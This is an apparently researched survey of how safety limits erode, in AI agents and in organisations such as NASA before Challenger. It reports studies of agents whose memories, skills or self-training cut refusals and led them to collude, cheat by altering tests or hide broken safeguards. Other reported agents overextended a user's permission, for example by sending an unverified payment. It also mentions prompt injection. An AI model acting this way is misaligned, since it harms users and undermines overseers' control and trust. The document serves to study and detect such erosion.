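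Other evidence suggests the opposite. Bach and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues in which larger models reverted faster at first, then more slowly, towards the behaviour they had before safety training. Three sizes from one family are too few to settle the question, and neither Cao and colleagues nor Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested frontier models or fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

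How a developer retrains a model may matter as much as the model's size. A customer who fine-tunes a finished model on ordinary instructions does much the same as these researchers did, so their results probably apply best there, unless the provider adds safety examples. OpenAI describes a different process for its own updates, in which safety remains one of the reward signals. The model is then still trained for safety, and the greater risk is that a new reward outweighs the safety signal, as seen in GPT-4o.

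## Do agents that learn from their own experience loosen their limits?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or operating a web browser. Some agents keep changing after release, without a developer choosing the new data. They train on problems they set themselves, save notes about what worked, write tools for later use or rearrange the steps of their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes *misevolution* when they lead to unintended harm, and reports misevolution for all four kinds of change.

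### How a memory loosens a fixed model

A memory can loosen an agent's limits even if its weights never change, because a model's answer depends on its whole input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output y of such an agent as:

> y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of stored entries the system retrieves for it, and π is the fixed model. Every completed task can add to the store, so the system may refuse a harmful request one month and answer it the next.

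Suppose an office assistant has deleted 300 old folders and saved a short procedure each time. When someone asks it to delete a folder of tax records, it retrieves the three closest entries, which all describe how to delete a folder. They include no case where it should have stopped, because it met few such cases and those left no finished task to save. The entries make the model more likely to act, much as fine-tuning on plain instructions does, but an engineer can undo this change by deleting the entries.

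Pruning memories can worsen this imbalance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that selects memories only by task performance gradually loses the safety-critical ones. Later versions of the agent then have no record that the limit existed. This would repeat the avoidance loop, with memories in place of training data.

### Misevolution by memory, workflow, training and tools

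Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent with a memory refused far fewer harmful requests when given strategies from its earlier work. The agent, which ran on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests, down from 99.4 per cent without them, and produced successful harmful code for 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter ended in neither a refusal nor a success.

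The table shows the results for which Shao and colleagues give figures before learning, after learning and after a simple remedy. Each remedy was an added instruction, such as telling the agent that its memories were for reference only.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
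| Memory of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow for writing code | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow for writing code | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For the coding agent, the instruction restored only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points of lost refusals.

In the third row, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, pairing high ratings with a shortcut. One medical agent, whose record showed success with reassurance, advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The result shows how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often they would build one. To study that, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a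 high rating. Each check used only ten test queries, so the measurements are coarse.

The workflow's refusal rate could fall without any part of the system becoming less careful. An automatic search for better coding performance produced a workflow that writes three drafts independently and combines them. If each draft has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, these chances are independent, and the final answer is a refusal only when all three drafts are, the refusal rate should be 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. Refusals of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match is partly luck. The combining step also favoured more detailed drafts, which were sometimes the more harmful ones.

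Self-training produced a more gradual decline in safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe replies trended downwards, although the training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started. That model was a base model, without the training that usually teaches refusals, so the share might fall differently in an assistant with firmer refusals.

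The results for tools are weaker evidence of erosion. Agents built and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of trials on average, and even the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of software packages with hidden malicious code. An instruction to check for danger raised that refusal rate to 69.0 per cent. But these tests have no earlier, safer version of the agent for comparison, so the agents may have had this weakness from the start.

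### Harmless experience and saved skills

To test whether a longer input alone distracts a model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved memories with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent without memory, 51 per cent with memories of harmless tasks and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. The content of the memories therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise. Retrieving more entries at a time also made agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

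When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusals, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. Language models fine-tuned on stored refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, seem at first to contradict this. They studied agents that save procedures as *skills*, files of instructions that the agents can retrieve for later tasks. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends files of passwords to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team standard. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the password-leaking script again.

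The study tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills after malicious requests, and 15 later caused harm in a new session of harmless requests. The average rate of such harm was 13.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent when the earlier requests had also been harmless.

Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues checked whether an agent would do harm while carrying out a harmless one. Together, the results suggest that a harmless history makes an agent more likely to obey a harmful request but seldom leads it to do damage unasked. The history usually has to contain harmful procedures for that to happen, but a few are enough. In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, three malicious tasks brought the rate of later harm to 35.3 per cent,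 and six more raised it only to 41.3 per cent.

The proposed remedy, SafeEvolve, reviews each skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. The reviewer may only delete or narrow unsafe steps. On one agent, this cut later harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A version that also tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks kept completion at 52.0 per cent and harm at 5.3 per cent. A control that reviewed skills only for usefulness reduced harm to 8.0 per cent and raised completion to 72.0 per cent, so general quality review accounts for much of the reduction in harm.

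### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines what happens when the environment rewards an agent for breaking its constraints, which those earlier experiments did not do. The title refers to a shift in which recent rewards come to outweigh the behaviour that training instilled.

In the single-agent setting, a model solved mathematics problems either by running code, which deducted 0.7 from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the model can solve an easy problem either way, it nets 1.0 without code and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, running code gives a higher expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. With its weights fixed, each model saw some easy problems and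 their rewards, then had to solve hard ones.

Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B received extra training to use code when appropriate. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other from rewards based on comparing answers within a group (GRPO). The table shows the share of hard problems on which each model ran code.

| Easy problems seen first | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO |
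|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

After five easy problems, both versions lost all or nearly all of the advantage they had gained from the extra training. Accuracy on hard problems fell from 62.4 to 49.0 per cent with DPO and from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent with GRPO, while the original model lost only 4.5 points. Running code resembles following a safety rule in that it takes a little effort every time and matters only occasionally.

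The second setting tested whether rule-breaking spreads by imitation. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude, saw what the others had done, and chose again, for three rounds. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by a factor of 1.2. If too few did, it shrank by a factor of 0.8. An agent that stayed out kept what it had. Colluding therefore pays on average when:

> 1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1, or p > 0.5

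where p is the chance that enough others join. When success required four colluders, DPO cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8 to 57.1 per cent and GRPO cut it to 35.7, but collusion then climbed again. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion died down, often almost to zero.

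Han and colleagues designed rewards that favour deviation, so their results show that training can give way to such incentives, but not how often agents encounter them in practice. User ratings created a real incentive of this kind in the GPT-4o update. Training gave stronger protection in a third test, where groups of agents had to bargain a number up or down. The DPO version kept to its assigned side over six rounds, while the original model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly deviated from theirs.

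### Newer models and their own notes

Most of these agents ran on older models, but *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent first did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The agent then got high-stakes tasks in which inspection would reveal a reason to ask before acting. In one, an agent that had written itself a note not to ask for confirmation sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

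The table gives the share of everyday high-stakes tasks, as opposed to coding ones, in which the agent went ahead without asking.

| Claude model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

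The agents' notes usually left out the context of the permission, and 93 per cent of the 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. But notes that a reviewing model rated as narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones, so some of the overreach happens when the agent reads the note. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but it also took more unsafe actions when it had its notes.

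Newer models did better on this test, but not on every test. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then worked on problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so that passing them required cheating. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 per cent, whereas Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 percentage points. Fable 5's rate rose from 22 to 34 per cent among finished runs, but only from 18 to 19 per cent when runs that hit the message limit are included and counted as honest.

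Memory can also tighten a limit. After users described being hurt by careless praise, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

An agent can also lose track of a limit during a single long job. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that safety constraints from earlier in the job sometimes stopped governing a task when the agent resumed it. This happened in seven models, and the rate reached 11.5 per cent on GPT-5.5.

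### Erosion, adaptation and skill

An agent with a memory may complete more harmful requests simply because it has become more competent. Zhao and colleagues had annotators examine cases where a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On household tasks, between 18 and 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the memory corrected the format of the agent's plan, and the earlier response had been safe only because of the formatting error. Most of the remaining cases came from procedures that were harmless in the setting where the agent learned them.

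Adapting to a user can also look like erosion. If a shop wants its agent to be generous with refunds, an agent that learns to grant them has adapted correctly. Liang and colleagues largely avoid this ambiguity by choosing test tasks where the right action doesn't depend on the agent's memory. For example, permission to delete a to-do file has no bearing on a payment run.

Short experiments make it hard to tell whether an agent's limits loosen once or keep loosening. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory that already contained misleading advice and followed them for three rounds. One large model, Qwen3-235B, gave unsafe answers to 76.9, 77.8 and 76.9 per cent of questions. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the figures were 76.9, 86.1 and 83.1 per cent. Biased feedback therefore raised the rate of unsafe answers in later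 rounds, but most of the problem was already present in the first.

In the longest run, which lasted over 800 steps, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of harmful web tasks the agent carried out rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level. In their shorter runs, the rate typically jumped early and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues found no steady trend in Opus 4.8 either. It altered correct tests to hide broken safeguards in 7 per cent of trials after one session of test repair, 8 per cent after five, 41 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after fifteen. With only six sequences of sessions at each length, some of that variation may be chance. On present evidence, memory loosens limits more in jumps than gradually, while self-training loosens them more steadily.

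### A guardrail that edits its own checks

Some agents work under a separate guardrail, which can itself learn. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, use two copies of a language model and a shared memory of safety checks:

1. When the agent proposes an action, the first copy looks up the checks stored for similar actions.
2. It adds checks for risks they miss and merges or rewrites repetitive ones, following written safety criteria.
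3. The second copy carries out each check, by reasoning or with a tool. It deletes any check that it considers redundant, wrong or an obstacle to legitimate actions.
4. If any check fails, the guardrail blocks the action. The surviving checks go back into memory.

AGrail, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed 95.6 per cent of harmless actions on a computer and stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in files. To test learning, Luo and colleagues filled its memory with irrelevant checks and presented the same action repeatedly. The stored checks moved towards the correct set and settled after about four repetitions. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, accuracy varied considerably with the order of the cases.

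They didn't measure whether checks wear away over hundreds of different actions. Deletion is the likeliest way for that to happen, because a check against a rare danger almost never finds anything and can easily look redundant. The written criteria work in the other direction, since the first copy can use them to recreate a missing check. If each use brings a chance q of wrongly deleting a needed check and a chance r of restoring it once it is gone, the check will be missing for this share of the time in the long run:

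> q / (q + r)

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance (q) of losing a safety check at each step, and the guardrail has a 50 per cent chance (r) of restoring a missing check. In the long run, the check is missing q/(q + r) of the time, or about 2 per cent, and the losses don't accumulate. If the guardrail also learned its criteria from experience, and r fell to 0.1 per cent, the check would be missing about 91 per cent of the time.

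## Do human organisations loosen their safety limits in the same way?

People also relax safety limits during long periods without accidents. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the disaster and developed the concept of *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong yet.

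### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The secondary ring backed up the primary one, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield both from the burning fuel. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original limit on damage was zero.

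In a pressure test in 1977, the joint opened slightly instead of closing, which could keep the secondary ring from fitting tightly. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center later called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". In December 1982, NASA stopped classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup. The joint then no longer met NASA's rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so NASA granted it a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

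Meanwhile, inspectors were finding damage in boosters recovered from the sea.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring lost 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of rubber | No mention in the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in two joints | Acceptable, because analysis put the maximum erosion at 0.090 inches and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
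| January 1985 | Hot gas passed primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring lost 0.032 | A formal constraint on launches, which the booster manager then waived six times in a row |

Some evidence supported the 1984 decision. But the supposed maximum of 0.090 was based on the assumption that the primary ring sealed first and then lost rubber to a jet of gas. In April 1985 the ring never sealed, so gas flowed past it for longer and removed almost twice that much rubber.

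Marshall's managers concluded that a leak test before the flight had used too little pressure, which meant putty could hide a faulty ring. They raised the pressure for that type of joint, as they had already done for the joints between the cases. However, the test blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The joints between the cases were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half the flights after their test pressure rose to 200 pounds per square inch. Both organisations knew the test could cause damage, but they kept the higher pressure to make sure the seals passed.

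Each damaged ring was a near miss, and people drew opposite lessons from it. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between the cases could destroy a shuttle. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, saw a wide margin, because the worst erosion in those joints had been 0.053 inches and a test ring had already sealed with 0.125 inches missing. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12 per cent.

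### The night before the launch

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. In Thiokol's tests, a compressed ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), their lowest temperature at any previous launch. The Commission heard that a senior Marshall official said he was "appalled" by this advice. Participants pointed out that gas had got past rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the risk.

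Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching. He later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In earlier reviews, engineers had always had to prove that the shuttle was ready. The Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

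The managers had looked for a link with temperature only among flights with damaged rings, where none was apparent. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

> (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

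That is about 1 in 300. Choosing the comparison after the accident makes the link look somewhat stronger than it would have beforehand, but the data were available before the launch. The joint that failed was at about 31°F (−1°C).

### Following the rules into danger

On Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe. They followed their organisation's rules and standards, and by those standards damaged rings had come to count as normal. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that she rejected the "amoral calculator" view, in which managers knowingly risked lives.

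Much of the record fits her account. Managers discussed the damage at formal reviews and got their waivers signed. The official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. But some people broke rules. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the senior managers of the shuttle programme apparently never heard about the 1985 constraint.

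The Commission judged the managers more harshly. According to the NASA history *Power to Explore*, it concluded that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The disagreement affects the remedy, because stricter enforcement would help against deliberate rule-breaking but would do little if the rules themselves had come to permit the danger.

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

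*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a more general explanation. In its model, an organisation operates between three boundaries, which mark bankruptcy, an impossible workload and unsafe work. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work towards the safety boundary, which people often can't see. Everyday variations in how people work give them many chances to find cheaper and easier methods.

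Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times that people need them, so both fail once in 10,000. If cost-cutting weakens one until it fails half the time, both fail once in 200. With one dangerous event a month, it would still take almost 17 years, on average, for an accident to reveal the problem.

In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, people in different departments made separate decisions about load, passenger numbers, schedule and docking. Each was trying to work efficiently, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. He concluded that safety campaigns help only while they keep countering the pressure to cut costs. Wider margins may not last either, because people adapt and use them up. He thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than relying on a large margin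 that wears away unpredictably.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned these ideas into a computer simulation. Pressure to improve performance shifted the boundary of what the organisation accepted, and could leave the organisation "flirting with the margin" at a very high risk of disaster. In a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described. This makes the mechanism he proposed more credible, but a simulation built on his assumptions can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

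Managers could stop a safety margin from drifting, with far fewer accidents, if they also widened it after near misses. Suppose they cut the margin by 1 unit after each quiet month and add 50 units after each accident. The margin stays level in the long run only if there is one accident for every 50 quiet months, or about one every four years. Adaptive conformal inference balances quiet steps against errors in the same way. If the managers also add 50 units after each near miss, and near misses are ten times as common as accidents, the margin stays level with about one accident every 47 years. The shuttle's managers lost this benefit by treating near misses as reassurance.

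### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* calls slow movement towards the edge of safety "drift into failure". Its main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The manufacturer, Douglas, originally advised airlines to grease the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996.

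The interval between inspections for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. At the aircraft's last inspection, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. A later measurement showed less wear, and the airline returned the plane to service without replacing any parts. Technicians did not have to record these measurements, so a steady increase in wear could go unnoticed.

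Dekker attributes such drift to an imbalance in feedback. A longer interval immediately saves time and money, which the airline can measure. The loss of safety is much harder to measure, and each safe landing seems to confirm the decision. The next extension then starts from the new interval.

According to Dekker, nobody broke a rule in extending the intervals, and the regulator agreed to the changes in wear inspections. However, the recovered screw showed no sign that it had been adequately greased at the last scheduled service, and it might have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the original schedule, one missed service would have left it without fresh grease for about 600 to 700 hours, so the longer interval had made an ordinary mistake much more dangerous.

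### The organisations that didn't crash

These histories have a serious weakness because investigators chose the cases after knowing how they ended. Suppose 80 per cent of airlines extend their maintenance intervals, whether or not they later have a crash. Investigators would then find extended intervals before 80 per cent of crashes, even if the extensions had caused none of them. To estimate the danger, they would also need to know how many airlines extended their intervals without a crash.

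Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They say their cases, which also include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalization in every industry examined, from healthcare to oil and gas. But the review covered studies that applied the concept, so it can't establish how often normalization ends in failure either.

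The theory can also be hard to refute. If an organisation relaxes a rule and has no accident, a defender can say it has been lucky so far, and if it tightens the rule, the defender can credit a successful safety campaign. Hindsight adds to this difficulty, because a decision that seemed reasonable at the time can look reckless after a crash.

Some warnings existed before the accidents, which answers the charge that investigators invented the danger afterwards. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before *Challenger* broke apart, and NASA already had the temperature data in its files. But we still don't know how many equally urgent memos concerned parts that never failed.

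Another reply is to ask what new evidence people had when they relaxed a limit. Douglas received reports of unexpectedly fast wear after only a year of flights, yet the greasing intervals still grew. That looks more like erosion than learning. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies' safety policies. The policies should change after new safety information if companies are learning, and loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalizing deviance. This prediction is falsifiable, which makes it more useful than another history of a disaster.

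### Fifty harmless prompts

People can learn the wrong lesson from rare dangers without any pressure from managers. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, and 100 workers each perform it 200 times. The chance that a given worker sees no accident is:

> 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So about 82 workers never see one. The other 18 see at least one in 200, which makes the risk look at least five times as high as it is. The workers' average estimate is about right, but most of them would probably vote to relax the rule.

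Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested how well people stay alert to dangerous commands. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers using Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

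Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the dangerous command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with a run of harmless requests making people less careful. However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, and tiredness could cause the same decline as misplaced confidence.

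Anthropic gave the same known dangerous commands to its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them and allowed the other 11 per cent, whereas human approvers had allowed 86 per cent. Replacing a human check with an automated one can therefore make a limit stricter. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

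### Trust in Claude Code

The testers worked for one session each, while real users may supervise an agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

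This pattern is consistent with earned trust, since users may learn which tasks the agent does well, stop approving every step and intervene only when something goes wrong. This approach suits software because people can test and review it before release. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

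The pattern also fits erosion. If nothing serious has gone wrong, users may stop checking for serious mistakes even though the risk hasn't changed. The increase in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of steps uninterrupted.

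Anthropic offers other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and new users had to approve each action until they changed the default settings. The study also covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have trusted the agent from the start.

To distinguish earned trust from erosion, researchers would need to give the same users dangerous requests when the users are new and again after hundreds of sessions. The share they approve would rise if their caution had eroded, but stay the same or fall if the trust was earned. The experiment with paid testers measured this share, but only within a single session.

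Users' saved settings show more clearly how permissions accumulate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without approval. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Such rules resemble SafeOpt's safe set in that a permission can remain long after the user has forgotten the reason for it. We can't tell from these figures how many of the permitted commands were dangerous.

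### Warnings about AI companies

Some writers argue that AI companies are repeating NASA's mistake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger about systems that act on the output of language models. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, and the model may follow them. Rehberger argues that companies know this but gradually reduce human oversight because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

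Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of normalization in earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that fails to reach decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue that all four now operate at leading AI companies, citing competition between companies, the departures of safety researchers, and the companies' control over their own safety tests.

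Both works present arguments without measuring how often companies relaxed a safeguard after a quiet period, or how often the relaxation caused harm. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence also fits organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI companies are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

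### What carries over to algorithms

The most direct parallel is learning from the absence of accidents. A Lagrange multiplier falls during a quiet period on much the same evidence that leads a manager to relax a rule after another safe flight. Dekker's imbalance in feedback also has a close counterpart in a warehouse robot that receives a reward for every delivery but almost always has a recorded cost of zero. If engineers compare each new version of the robot's constraint only with the previous one, many small changes can add up, as they did in the greasing schedule.

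The social causes mostly don't apply to an algorithm. People may loosen a limit because they fear losing a contract, want to defend an earlier decision or feel intimidated by an appalled official. Evidence can also be condensed before it reaches senior managers, as when Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the January 1985 flight was cut to a single chart before a meeting with them. These pressures affect an algorithm only through the people who choose its data, threshold and updates.

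People can also foresee dangers in conditions they have never tried, which simple update rules can't do. Boisjoly inferred from stiff rubber and blackened grease that launching would be dangerous at temperatures in which no shuttle had flown. But engineers can build some of this caution into an algorithm. With a sound estimate of how quickly cold makes the seals less safe, SafeOpt would probably have ruled out a launch 22°F colder than any before.

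## How can erosion be detected before an accident?

Counting accidents is too slow a way to detect erosion in a safety limit. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots makes 100,000 passes a month and averages one accident per million passes, or one every ten months. If erosion doubles the accident rate, the average gap falls to five months. But 39 per cent of gaps would be five months or shorter even at the old rate, so an accident within five months is only weak evidence of erosion.

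Proving safety with failure-free trials alone is just as slow, by the rule of three. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker that can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles. The car maker would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, and start again after every update to the car's policy.

### Signs that appear earlier

The distance to the boundary can shrink well before a limit becomes dangerous. With a person 2.1 metres away, the braking formula leaves the warehouse robot 33 centimetres to spare at 1.0 metre per second, 18 centimetres at 1.1 and 2 centimetres at 1.2. If successive updates raise the learned limit from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.2, each is still a sound relaxation, but the trend is a warning that the next update may go too far.

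Language models have a similar margin. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. If that chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand over several updates, a test that makes the request once before the updates and once after them will almost certainly not show the behaviour either time.

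Near misses are more common than accidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But the definition of a near miss has to stay outside the learning system. If the robot uses its own danger estimate to identify near misses, an update that lowers the estimate also lowers the count.

Blocked attempts are easy to log, and in Pong they revealed that the policy was forgetting what it had learned while the Blocker was still preventing every catastrophe. But they can mislead when the constraint itself erodes. Suppose a policy attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a month, and the share that the constraint blocks falls from 99 to 90 per cent. Blocked attempts then fall from 990 to 900, which could be mistaken for the policy attempting fewer dangerous actions.

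A frozen copy of the original constraint would reveal the difference. It runs in the background on the same situations, without controlling the robot, and engineers count the actions that the current version permits but the frozen one would have blocked. In this example there would be about 90 a month, and nobody needs to know the true limit to count them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, uses a related measure:

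> D = probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcome might be to answer, abstain or pass the request to a person. A change isn't necessarily a fault, so engineers have to inspect the requests behind it. D also misses harmful changes to an answer's content when both versions answer.

A frozen copy can't reveal dangers it missed from the start. To detect those, engineers need a *probe set*, a fixed collection of known dangerous cases that they keep out of training. The most direct measure of erosion is the share of these cases that each version of the constraint permits.

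### Why the reference has to stay fixed

Suppose each update to a constraint lowers the share of dangerous cases it blocks by 0.5 percentage points. Engineers approve any update that lowers the share by no more than 1 point from the previous version, so every update passes. After 40 updates, the share has fallen by 20 points. If the engineers had compared each version with the original, using the same limit, the third update would have failed.

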